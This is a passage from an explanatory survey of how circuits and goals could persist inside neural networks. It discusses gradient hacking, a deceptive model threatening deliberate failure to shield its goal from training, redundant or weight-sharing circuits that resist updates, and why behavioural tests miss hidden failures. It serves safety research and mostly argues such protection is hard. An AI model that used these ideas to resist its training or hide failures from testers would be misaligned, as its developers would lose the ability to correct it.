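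It is unclear whether this was a demon or an ordinary trap. A commenter reproduced the stall with only one side dimension and an ε of 0.10. With only one pattern, competition between patterns can't have caused that stall. The model's author replied that some random landscapes didn't trap the search, which suggested that the type of pattern mattered. The commenter answered that the author's example was unusual because its ridges were exactly at right angles to x₀, and that even there progress slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. The search may simply have caught on the first ridge that wasn't at right angles to x₀. A better test would run the 16-pattern landscape many times with different noise and check whether the patterns that deflect the search most strongly are the ones that grow.

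The author agreed that the model was contrived and that it gives little evidence of how common demons are. Its formula guarantees that moving in a certain direction strengthens a certain pattern, and a real network may have no such link. The damage is also visible in the loss, which stops falling. A developer could tell from the flat curve that training had stalled, though not that much lower values were available. The model therefore doesn't show a part doing harm while the loss looks normal.

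### Threats against the training process

Gradient hacking could take two forms. In one, an agent inside the model has a goal, works out that training would change it, and acts to influence the changes. In the other, a circuit has no goal or plan but is hard for training to alter. This kind of circuit is more like a driving gene, which benefits from the way inheritance works. Such a circuit is most likely where a design shields some weights from updates, or where disturbing the circuit would raise the loss. If training kept producing new variants, the most resistant would last longest, and more elaborate forms of resistance might build up.

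In an early proposal for how a model could protect its goal from training, the model would check whether its goal had changed and deliberately fail badly if it had. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would supposedly leave the goal unchanged, and the model would never actually need to fail.

*Thoughts on gradient hacking* argues that a threat to fail has no effect on training until it is carried out, because the gradient measures only the slope of the loss at the current weights. Suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit of some trait x, but the model fails whenever x is above 5. Just below 5, gradient descent still increases x, so training pushes x past 5 and the model fails. Training may then go back and forth across the threshold, but once the model is actually failing, gradient descent can change whatever causes the failures.

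A gradual threat can hold the trait in place, but it adds to the loss. If the model's deliberate failures add (x − 5)² to the loss whenever x is above 5, the total is lowest when x is 5.5. The penalty then stays at 0.25, and every weight that contributes to it gets a gradient that would reduce the penalty. Training could therefore weaken the model's tendency to carry out the threat or its ability to detect changes in the trait.

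The post accepts that an intelligent and determined agent might be hard to change this way, especially if it can leave itself messages that last between training episodes. If the agent's memory and surroundings reset completely after each episode, gradient descent is more likely to return the weights to where they were before the hacking began.

The person who made the original proposal replied that a deceptive model might already have an almost perfect loss. Training would then put very little pressure on its goal, and a gradual threat would only have to counteract random drift. The post's answer is that advanced systems will train on tasks too complex to perform perfectly, and that developers can keep making the tasks harder.

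### Why the gradient is hard to evade

The broader case against gradient hacking is that backpropagation calculates a gradient for every weight that affects the loss, including the weights of a circuit that interferes with training. Suppose a chain of three weights, a, b and c, adds an unwanted amount abc to an output that would otherwise be correct. If all three weights are 1 and the loss is half the squared error, each has a gradient of 1. One step of size 0.1 reduces each weight to 0.9 and the unwanted amount to 0.729. A single step can therefore weaken the circuit's inputs, internal workings and connections to the rest of the network all at once.

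An agent also can't bargain with plain gradient descent. Each update depends only on the current gradient, so past or possible future reductions in loss don't affect it. Genetic algorithms leave more room for harmful parts because they accept or reject groups of changes together, so a useful change can carry a harmful one with it.

A circuit with no effect on the training outputs would receive no gradient, but weight decay would still shrink it. How quickly it shrinks depends on the training settings. Decay was strong in the clock problem, but if each step removed only 0.003% of a weight, halving that weight would take about 23,000 steps. An idle circuit could therefore survive a short training run.

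Real training departs from this ideal. Engineers cap very large gradients, some components block gradients, and progress is slow where the loss is almost flat. A harmful circuit could last longer under any of these conditions. But engineers can check for them without understanding the circuit. They know where their design blocks gradients, and they can record which gradients they cap and measure how flat the loss is.

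It is harder to check whether averaging over a batch of examples could protect a circuit from training. A circuit might raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so that its gradients cancel out and making it slightly weaker wouldn't lower the average loss. Training would then keep the circuit as an ordinary compromise, because its benefits on some examples balance its harm on others.

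The case against self-protection is weaker in reinforcement learning, because the model's actions affect which examples it learns from. Suppose a model chooses between two actions and picks the better one with probability p. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average push towards the better action is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. A part that kept the model from trying an action would therefore weaken the signal that could correct it. A model can also stop trying an action by accident, which is one reason engineers make agents try actions at random.

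### Redundancy and shared weights

A reader of *Thoughts on gradient hacking* suggested that two harmful circuits could protect each other if either was enough to cause a failure. Let their strengths, u and v, range from 0 to 1. The strength of the failure is then

1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)

and the effect of slightly weakening the first circuit is proportional to 1 − v. When both are at full strength, weakening either one alone makes no difference, so neither gets a gradient.

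A sceptic replied that if both circuits respond to the same internal signal, gradient descent will weaken the signal. This objection holds unless the signal is so strong that weakening it slightly has no effect. Weight decay is a more general problem for redundant circuits. Once it has reduced both strengths to 0.9, the effect of weakening one rises from zero to 0.1, and the gradient starts to remove them. Dropout also exposes each circuit to the gradient whenever it switches off the other, though it can encourage redundancy too.

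It is also hard to explain how the second circuit would arise, since gradient descent does not favor building a spare that changes nothing. The reader who proposed redundancy suggested that both circuits might begin as useful, general-purpose subnetworks and become harmful later. Another reader doubted this, because the rest of the network would probably come to rely on whichever circuit was slightly better.

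Sharing weights with useful computation could give more lasting protection. Suppose a weight w produces a useful output, which should be 1, and also a harmful side effect. The loss is

½(1 − w)² + ½kw²

where k measures how much the side effect matters. The loss is lowest when w is 1/(1 + k). If k is 0.1, training keeps w at about 0.91, and most of the side effect remains.

The protection disappears if another weight controls the side effect separately. If the side effect is hw instead of w, the gradient for h is khw², so training reduces h until the side effect is gone, while w rises to 1. But k includes only harm on the training examples. If the side effect appears only on other inputs, k is zero and the gradient doesn't reduce h. Weight decay still does, unless h is also useful for something else.

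In BERT, the shortcut and the better method both depend on some of the same word-matching heads, but nothing in the experiments suggests that these heads developed protection against training.

Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, asked readers to construct a gradient hacker that meets three conditions or prove that none can exist. The network must take its own weights as input. Training must return it to a particular set of weights from any nearby starting point, even though a better set exists elsewhere. Some of the network's internal signals, averaged over the training data, must equal the gradient.

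Any network near a poor local minimum returns to an inferior set of weights. The extra requirement is that the network calculates how training would change it. One reader proposed a layer that calculates the gradient but has no connection to the output. Another pointed out that the weights in such a layer could vary without affecting the loss, so training wouldn't return them to their original values. Fixing them in place would avoid this only by excluding them from training. Larsen also rejected a network with every weight at zero, because on most datasets a small disturbance would move it away from zero permanently.

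The definition doesn't require the calculated gradient to influence training. Even a valid example would therefore not necessarily be a part that protects itself.

### How sub-agents might arise

An agent can't protect its goal from inside a network unless the network contains one. Kidd's *Selection processes for subagents* proposes five pressures that might produce several:

| Pressure | How it might favour sub-agents |
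|---|---|
| Little time to decide | One part plans how to fight and another how to flee, and the system chooses when it learns how strong the predator is |
| A bias towards small circuits | Training finds several short circuits, each with one goal, more easily than one large circuit for all the goals |
| A need to predict other agents | The system builds internal models of other agents and starts to use them in its own decisions |
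| Demands that change separately | Separate circuits for finding food and avoiding predators can adapt without disrupting each other |
| Better results from internal opposition | One part looks for faults in what another proposes |

Kidd reports no tests of these and suggests experiments for only two. To test the effect of having little time, researchers could supply a crucial fact only at a network's last layer and see whether earlier layers had computed separate plans. To test the bias towards small circuits, they could train networks of different depths on a goal that several simple functions nearly achieve, then check whether deeper networks divide the work more.

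For the second experiment, a reader suggested having the network find the median of two equally large groups of numbers combined, a task that researchers could adjust by changing how much the groups overlap. If the groups are far apart, the median is halfway between the highest number in the lower group and the lowest number in the upper group, so separate circuits could find those two numbers. As the groups overlap more, the network has to make more comparisons between them.

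Earlier experiments bear on these ideas only indirectly. In Saxe and Lewallen's networks, the shared pathway learned faster, which counts against separation when tasks have a common structure. Rollins and Schrum built the modules into their predators' design, so their experiment doesn't show how modules would arise.

All five pressures favour sub-agents because sub-agents help the whole system perform, so conflict with the whole would need another cause. Apparent conflict may also occur within a single agent. One of Kidd's readers argued that a mind can attend to only part of a possible future at a time. The same future may seem attractive when the mind considers one aspect and unattractive when it considers another, which could look like a dispute between sub-agents.

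### Gaining influence through rewarded behaviour

A part can benefit from training without interfering with it. In the behavioral selection model, proposed in 2025, a cognitive pattern, such as a goal or a habit of reasoning, gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads to its selection. The model still applies if the gradient can change the pattern, because a pattern can persist by lowering the loss.

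Several goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. A coding assistant might write correct programs because its goal is to help the user, to get a high score, or to avoid changes to its own goals. If these goals led to identical actions throughout training, the reward alone couldn't favour one over another. Which goal the network ended up with would depend on other things, such as which formed first or was easier for the network to represent.

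The way training assigns credit could also favour one pattern over another. In an example from *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, an agent's goal leads it to take a rewarded action at the end of an episode. The agent could decide on the action at the start and store the decision, or work it out again just before acting. If credit fades by 10% per step, reasoning done 20 steps before the reward gets about 12% of the full credit. Reasoning just before the action might therefore strengthen the goal more, even though the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

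The post presents this as speculation, and the effect depends on the training method. Some methods for training language models give every token in an answer the same credit, which would remove the advantage.

Selection through behaviour requires fewer assumptions than hacking the gradient. It needs no special protective feature, because a goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training could survive. But it protects a pattern only as long as the pattern produces rewarded behaviour, so any serious harm would have to occur in situations that training doesn't cover.

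### Harm too small for selection to remove

Harm that training does measure could persist if it is small enough. *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains the biological version of this limit with a population in which each of N offspring gets its type at random. If selection alone would give a variant the frequency q, chance adds a variance of q(1 − q)/N in each generation. In a population of 1,000, chance typically moves the frequency of a variant at 50% by 1.6 percentage points. If the variant reduces fitness by 0.01%, selection moves it by only 0.0025 points.

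The effects of selection accumulate over generations, but in a population of size N, chance tends to fix or eliminate a common variant within roughly N generations. Selection therefore has little influence on variants whose fitness differs by less than about 1/N, which is the noise floor. In real populations, N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of chance variation.

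Selection weakens gradually near the noise floor. By a standard formula, a new variant that lowers fitness by 0.01% in a population of 1,000 is about 90% as likely to take over as a neutral one. The figure is 31% for a 0.1% reduction and practically zero for a 1% reduction.

In 2026 the same reasoning was the basis for an argument that slightly harmful sub-agents could persist. Suppose a trait gives a sub-agent an advantage s over its rivals but costs the whole agent r × s. It can spread among sub-agents without being noticeable to selection among agents if

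1/N_sub < s < 1/(r × N_agent)

where N_sub and N_agent are the effective population sizes at the two levels. With 10,000 sub-agents, 1,000 agents and an r of 0.1, this includes any advantage between 0.01% and 1%. An advantage of 0.1%, for example, is ten times the noise floor for sub-agents. Its cost to the agent is 0.01%, a tenth of the noise floor for agents.

The range narrows as a sub-agent's gains become more damaging. If r is 1, perhaps because each sub-agent can veto the whole agent's actions, the range is 0.01% to 0.1%. If r is 10 or more, there is no range. By this argument, the whole agent needs more policing when its parts have more power, but some of the conflict is useful because slightly harmful variants add to the variety from which later improvements can come.

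The formula doesn't apply directly to a neural network because a network is not a population. *Selection As Noisy Channel* describes the mathematics for neural networks as unfinished. A follow-up compares the effect of mutations on an organism's traits with the effect of weight changes on a network's outputs. It also points out that noisy gradient descent can't detect very small differences in loss, but it doesn't derive a threshold for harmful circuits.

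We can calculate a rough threshold for a single weight. Suppose increasing the weight raises the loss at a constant rate g, and the noise in its gradient has a standard deviation of σ. After T steps of size η, the average gradient has moved the weight by ηgT, while independent noise has typically moved it by ησ√T. Noise has the larger effect if

g < σ/√T

If σ is 1 and training lasts a million steps, the threshold is 0.001. Larger batches lower it by reducing the noise.

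A weight below this threshold may remain harmful, but noise is just as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it. In the biological argument, the selfish trait spreads among sub-agents because it has an advantage s, which a circuit trained on the shared loss lacks. The noise floor can therefore explain why small flaws remain in a network, but not why circuits would become better at protecting themselves.

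### When parts become a new individual

Sub-agents that kept succeeding together might eventually form a new unit of selection, as single cells did when they evolved into animals. Biologists call such changes evolutionary transitions in individuality. *Design for an Individual* (Watson et al., 2022) describes why these transitions are hard to explain. Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation, and selection among animals explains why they still serve the body. But no animals existed when the transition began, so selection among the cells themselves must have favoured arrangements that later took away their ability to reproduce independently.

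Kinship is only part of the answer, because although the cells of an animal are usually close genetic copies, complex cells arose from unrelated microbes. Another proposal is that the surroundings provide the first groups. For example, microbes that grow in mats around separate reed stems live in groups even without a trait that holds them together. Successful groups can spread to empty stems, which favours microbes that cooperate. If the microbes then evolve ways to stay together, the groups can outlast the reeds. The weakness of this proposal is that the microbes might instead evolve ways to leave.

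Watson and colleagues argue that a new individual also needs a particular kind of interdependence. If a trait benefits a part whatever its partners do, selection among the parts already favours it, and the group affects only how fast it spreads. The group can change which trait wins if the best choice for a part depends on its partners. A simple case is a pair of cells that does well only if one reproduces and the other supports it:

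| | Partner reproduces | Partner supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Cell reproduces** | Low success | High success |
| **Cell supports** | High success | Low success |

Neither role is always better for a cell. The table has the same form as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A sum of separate contributions from each input can't reproduce this function, but a network with several layers can learn it. Watson and colleagues hypothesise that evolution organises the relationships between parts in a similar way, without a central controller and before the new individual exists.

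Neural networks already have this kind of interdependence. When two weights multiply each other, the best direction to change one depends on the sign of the other. But in a transition, the parts also lose the ability to reproduce separately, which circuits never had.

The comparison works better for systems that copy their parts, such as the market of prompts. Suppose some prompts began to succeed only in fixed teams, and the market began copying whole teams instead of single prompts. Selection would then favour prompts that helped their team, even if the team earned its money at the expense of the rest of the market.

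## Why tests of the whole model can miss the result

A test records a model's answers to a finite list of inputs, and for any such list, many different models give the same answers. Suppose a program should return whatever number it receives, and a tester tries 1, 2 and 3. A program that computes x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes because the extra term is zero at each of those inputs, but it returns 10 when given 4. Multiplying the extra term by any constant gives another program that passes. If the tester adds more inputs, adding a factor to the extra term for each one gives a program that passes the longer test.

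Neural networks have a similar freedom. Each correct answer puts a condition on the weights, and a network with far more weights than conditions can usually meet them all in many ways. Some of these alternatives produce the same output for every input. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so there is no need for a test to distinguish the two versions.

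Other differences can eventually change what the model does. Tests of the whole model can miss these differences if the test inputs don't reveal them, other parts make up for a missing one, failures are too rare to show up, or the effects of different parts cancel out.

### Same answers on the tests, different answers elsewhere

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that standard tests can't provide enough assurance that a widely used, general-purpose AI system is safe. Most methods for making a model do what people intend, such as training it on good answers or on human ratings, work by changing the training data. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines what the model does in new situations. Several structures can fit the same data equally well, so good results in training don't show which one the model has.

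Solid evidence shows that models with equal scores can behave differently. For example, the two-pathway network failed when an input changed sign, and the BERT runs disagreed about swapped sentences. This position paper doesn't measure how often such differences are dangerous.

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still differ inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so the picture a network draws shows all its outputs. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly picking the ones they found interesting. The researchers then gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

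The bred network represents the skull's symmetry in its early layers and uses mostly the same computation for both sides. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". Fractured means that the network does in several places what it could do once, and entangled means that features that should be independent affect each other. The researchers chose which weight changes to display, but they published the full set.

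The evidence that large language models have the same flaw is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave a total of 10 for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate mechanisms to count different things, although three trials are very few. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could have either one general way of counting or several separate ones that all work.

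### Which solution wins at equal loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a reason why some structures may be more likely than others with the same loss. It applies to Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based partly on how well it fits the data. A region of weights is therefore more probable if it contains many settings that fit well.

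The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the share of settings that fit well enough shrinks as the required fit gets stricter. (It is unrelated to the λ used earlier for weight decay.) *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the loss a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, 5.6% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. For the loss a² + b², which is zero at only one point, only 0.008% of settings do. λ is ½ for the first loss and 1 for the second.

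The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised probability, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. After n training examples it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the best point in the region. If two regions have the same L, the one with the smaller λ wins. With a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so a difference of 5 in λ makes a difference of about 69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. That corresponds to odds of 10³⁰ to 1.

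Those odds are less decisive than they look, because the first term grows much faster than the second. With a million examples, an advantage in loss of only 0.00007 per example would cancel the 69 nats. With less data, a simpler solution can win even though its loss is higher. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show that it does so as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in L)

If the simpler solution's λ is lower by 5 and its loss is higher by 0.001, it is favoured until there are about 55,000 examples. The concern is that the simpler solution could be a shortcut that only roughly follows what people intended, even when the intended behaviour fits the data best.

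None of this has to hold for gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the region to which Bayesian learning gives the most probability. In the clock problem, for example, the 29 circles are interchangeable, so they should all have the same λ, and the theory gives no reason to favour one over another. But in training, a circle's initial strength largely predicted whether it survived.

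It isn't clear that noise removes the difference between the two kinds of learning. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that a common model of noisy gradient descent assumes bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks often lack. According to *Math for AI safety*, a central open question is whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

Some evidence suggests that it can. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which small transformers had to infer a straight-line relationship from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising one with a higher λ. Bayesian learning would make the same switch as n increased. In this case, the simpler solution was also the one that generalised.

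The formula also leaves out smaller terms. In the full version, given in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the next term subtracts a multiple of log log n, unless it is zero. For a million examples, log log n is only 2.6, which is small compared with 69 nats but could matter when two solutions have nearly the same λ. According to *Programs as Singularities* (2025), the smaller terms probably play a significant role when the system is learning programs.

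### Parts that cover for each other

Researchers often try to find out what a component does by removing it and measuring how the output changes. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested how well this works on a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

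Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit when the disabled layer was in the middle of the network. A layer there that contributed 1 logit would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, so it hadn't learned to compensate by having parts randomly disabled during training.

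Later work has changed the explanation for this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. They found that self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Some of it occurred without any change in other attention heads or feed-forward layers. Before a language model calculates its logits, it divides the combined signal from all its components by a measure of the signal's size. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the rest of the signal ends up larger.

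Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and after it is removed, the rescaling raises everything else by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could make up for perhaps 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough guide.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair comes from opposition that already exists in the intact model. In four language models that had to judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then set the signal from these neurons to different strengths d, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

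contribution = own effect + γd

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, a component with an own effect of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes −2 logits in the intact model and 1 logit when the signal is gone. Its contribution rises by 3 logits even though it has no special response to damage.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted the results at strengths the researchers hadn't used to fit them. But the researchers picked components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not apply to the rest of a model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

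The practical problem remains after both corrections, because the output still understates what the removed component was doing. But the corrections weaken the idea that networks have spare parts, an idea that would have given the strong claim some support.

Researchers can miss backups when they remove parts one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. When it ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their contribution grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

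### Failures too rare to appear

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, or about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million clean tests.

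A circuit that misbehaves on one input in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests. In 10 million uses, it would misbehave about 100 times.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the model's real use. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each worded in 100 ways, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. The bound would then be 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If a failure depends on something that never occurs in the tests, the bound doesn't cover it.

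### Parts that cancel each other out

A small overall effect can hide two large opposing ones. This happened when cooperators stayed at 50% of the population although their share fell within both groups, and when a suppressor gene silenced a driver in fruit flies. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of opposition in language models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. In one task, a model must continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John", and others, called suppression heads, lower it.

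In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the suppression heads reduced the margin between the two names by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final margin. In the 12-billion-parameter version, they reduced it by only 0.2 logits, or 5% of the final margin. The model's answer reflects only the final margin, so it doesn't show how much the heads oppose each other.

Changing one side can upset the balance. Developers often compress a model by pruning or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely). Gupta and colleagues quantised ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with deliberately poor settings. These heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54, because the contributions of the suppression heads and other components also changed.

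Here the opposition reduced the damage, and the researchers left the suppression heads uncompressed. Damage to a suppressor could instead make the model's output worse. If one part pushes towards a harmful answer by 3 logits and another pushes back by 3, the two cancel out. If pruning then reduces the second push to 1, the net push is 2 logits towards the harmful answer.

Further training could also separate such a pair, because when two parts cancel, the loss depends only on their sum and doesn't hold either one at a particular strength. However, weight decay makes it hard for two parts to keep cancelling on every input, since they need weight but have no net effect. A lasting pair would probably need each part to be useful elsewhere. The experiments show ordinary components opposing each other, but not a harmful circuit hidden behind a suppressor.

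### Whether only behaviour matters

If nobody will change a model and the tests cover all its possible inputs, a difference that never affects behaviour doesn't matter, and behavioural tests will catch any difference that does affect it. For example, an evaluator can test the clock network on all 3,481 questions, and anyone who only wants a picture of that particular skull can use either network.

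Behavioural tests also have a good record of finding hidden differences. Researchers discovered that BERT runs differed, and that image classifiers did too, by trying new kinds of input, without looking inside the models. Testers can also look for inputs on which failures are more common. If failures were 1,000 times as common on those inputs as in ordinary use, 10,000 tests without a failure would reduce the plausible number of failures in 10 million uses from 3,000 to 3. But testers would need to know that the factor was 1,000, which is difficult to establish for a failure nobody has seen.

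More tests of the same kind may not show how a model handles new inputs. Between −1 and 1, the function |x|, which drops any minus sign, equals a zigzag wave that keeps rising and falling. At 2, |x| is 2 and the wave is 0. Tests between −1 and 1 can't tell the two apart, however many we run, so someone has to think of testing outside that range.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to the history of steam engines. Engineers improved the engines by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents, and making them safe then required a theory of heat. The comparison gives reason to expect trouble when models operate far outside tested conditions, but it can't show how far today's tests already fall short.

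Two networks that agree on every input can disagree after the same fine-tuning. Suppose one network computes k|x|, while the other computes a|x| for positive inputs and b|x| for negative ones. If k, a and b all start at 1, both networks compute |x|. Fine-tuning on positive inputs alone to reduce the slope to 0.25 changes k and a but leaves b at 1. At x = −1, the first network now gives 0.25 and the second still gives 1.

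In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this with the skull networks and similar ones that draw a butterfly and an apple. They fine-tuned each network on one part of its picture, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original, and repeated the cycle 30 times. The bred networks kept the rest of the picture largely intact, while the networks trained by gradient descent gradually corrupted it. Adding spare neurons to the bred networks made them forget more, even though the enlarged networks drew the same pictures at first.

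The advantage depended on what the networks had to learn. When the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, all the networks forgot a lot. Most of the other targets came from changing a single weight in a bred network, which could have favoured bred networks. The bred skull network also forgot less on two targets made with an image-editing program, but not all such targets worked equally well.

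Compression can expose differences too, and a test on a small model may not predict what happens in a large one. Gupta and colleagues compared models in which removing retrieval heads had taken away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. In Pythia-410M, the other components made up for the whole loss, but in the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Larger models also showed less repair after quantisation and pruning. The paper cites a study by Duan (2026) in which a compressed version of the language model Gemma-2-2B predicted text slightly better than the original, although 18.7% of the active internal features that Duan examined had degraded.

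Developers can address much of this problem by retesting after every change. In the fine-tuning and head-removal experiments, the damage showed up in the outputs after the researchers altered the networks, so a suitable test of the final version would have found it. Retesting is harder to rely on when a developer releases a model's weights and other people fine-tune or compress them, or when a system keeps learning during use, because people may be using a version that nobody has tested.

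## Measuring and limiting selection among parts

An investigator with access to a training run can look for selection directly by saving many checkpoints, choosing candidate parts, and measuring each part's size and its effect on the outputs at every checkpoint. The investigator then checks whether each part's growth matches its contribution to reducing the loss.

Over a short stretch of training, arithmetic can answer that question. If each weight w changes by Δw, the loss changes by about

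ΔL ≈ Σ (∂L/∂w) Δw

The investigator can add up the terms for one part's weights. For example, a weight that rises by 0.01 while its gradient is −2 lowers the loss by 0.02. In plain gradient descent on the full training set, no term is positive. A part whose total stays positive over many steps is worth examining, because something else must have moved its weights, such as momentum, batch noise, weight decay or a blocked gradient.

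But the sum doesn't detect crowding out. In the two-pathway network, both pathways lowered the loss as they grew, yet the first left almost no loss for the second to reduce.

### Removing a part

Ablation means removing a part, or replacing its output, and measuring how the model's answers change. Removing the first pathway from that network raises the loss from zero to about 0.48, while removing the second raises it to only 0.0002. Ablation therefore shows how much the model relies on a part now, but it doesn't show why the part grew.

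Repeating an ablation during training can reveal that a component's function has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a two-layer attention-only transformer. At step 8,500, removing one first-layer head harmed the model's predictions of certain common word patterns. Late in training, removing the same head mainly harmed the model's matching of brackets. By step 50,000, second-layer heads had taken over some of the earlier word patterns. Tracking only the first-layer head's size would have missed this change.

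The main weakness of ablation is that the result depends on what replaces the part. Suppose a head outputs 5 on half of all inputs and 7 on the other half. Replacing its output with zero changes it by 5 or 7, but replacing it with the average, 6, changes it by only 1. Self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the removed one, can also hide a part's role, so investigators need to remove parts in combination. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

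### Matching features across checkpoints

Ablation requires someone to choose the parts first, whereas a crosscoder looks for them. The signal inside a language model is a long list of numbers, few of which mean much individually. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this signal from a small number of active "features", chosen from thousands, and it uses the same features for several checkpoints. Apart from a constant,

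signal at checkpoint c ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ(c)

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is on the current input, and dᵢ(c) is the feature's direction at checkpoint c. The length of dᵢ(c) measures the feature's size. A penalty during the crosscoder's training pushes this length towards zero at checkpoints that lack the feature.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those then lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a distant noun, three features each made the largest contribution at different points in training. The later features may have displaced the earlier ones through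 competition, or they may have built on them.

A feature's effect can change even when accuracy doesn't. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens of training and then stayed stable up to 286 billion. For each feature, they divided its estimated effect at one checkpoint by the total of its effects at three:

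| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man", often as a singular noun | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

A feature's size is an unreliable guide to its effect. Bayazit and colleagues removed important features one at a time and compared the damage at pairs of checkpoints. In one comparison, the damage had a correlation of 0.32 with relative size and 0.93 with relative estimated effect. In another, the correlation was slightly higher for size, at 0.95 against 0.90. An investigator therefore needs to track both size and estimated effect.

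The main weakness of crosscoders is that they capture only part of the signal. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the real signal in the 286-billion-token checkpoint with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.54, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.7. The crosscoder could therefore miss a rarely active part. Ge and colleagues also found that a crosscoder occasionally splits one concept into several features, which could make a stable part seem to shrink. Finally, features are patterns in the signal, but gradient descent acts on weights, so a feature's growth doesn't identify the weights that gained.

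### Learning coefficients for single components

The learning coefficient λ can also describe one component, if the investigator holds all other weights fixed. The usual estimate samples settings of the component's weights near the trained ones and measures how much worse they are:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours settings with low loss. A high value means the data tightly constrain the component's weights.

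Wang and colleagues found that heads with similar jobs had similar curves of estimated λ during training. Two heads that continued repeated sequences ended with almost identical values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Removing that head also did more harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supported the difference.

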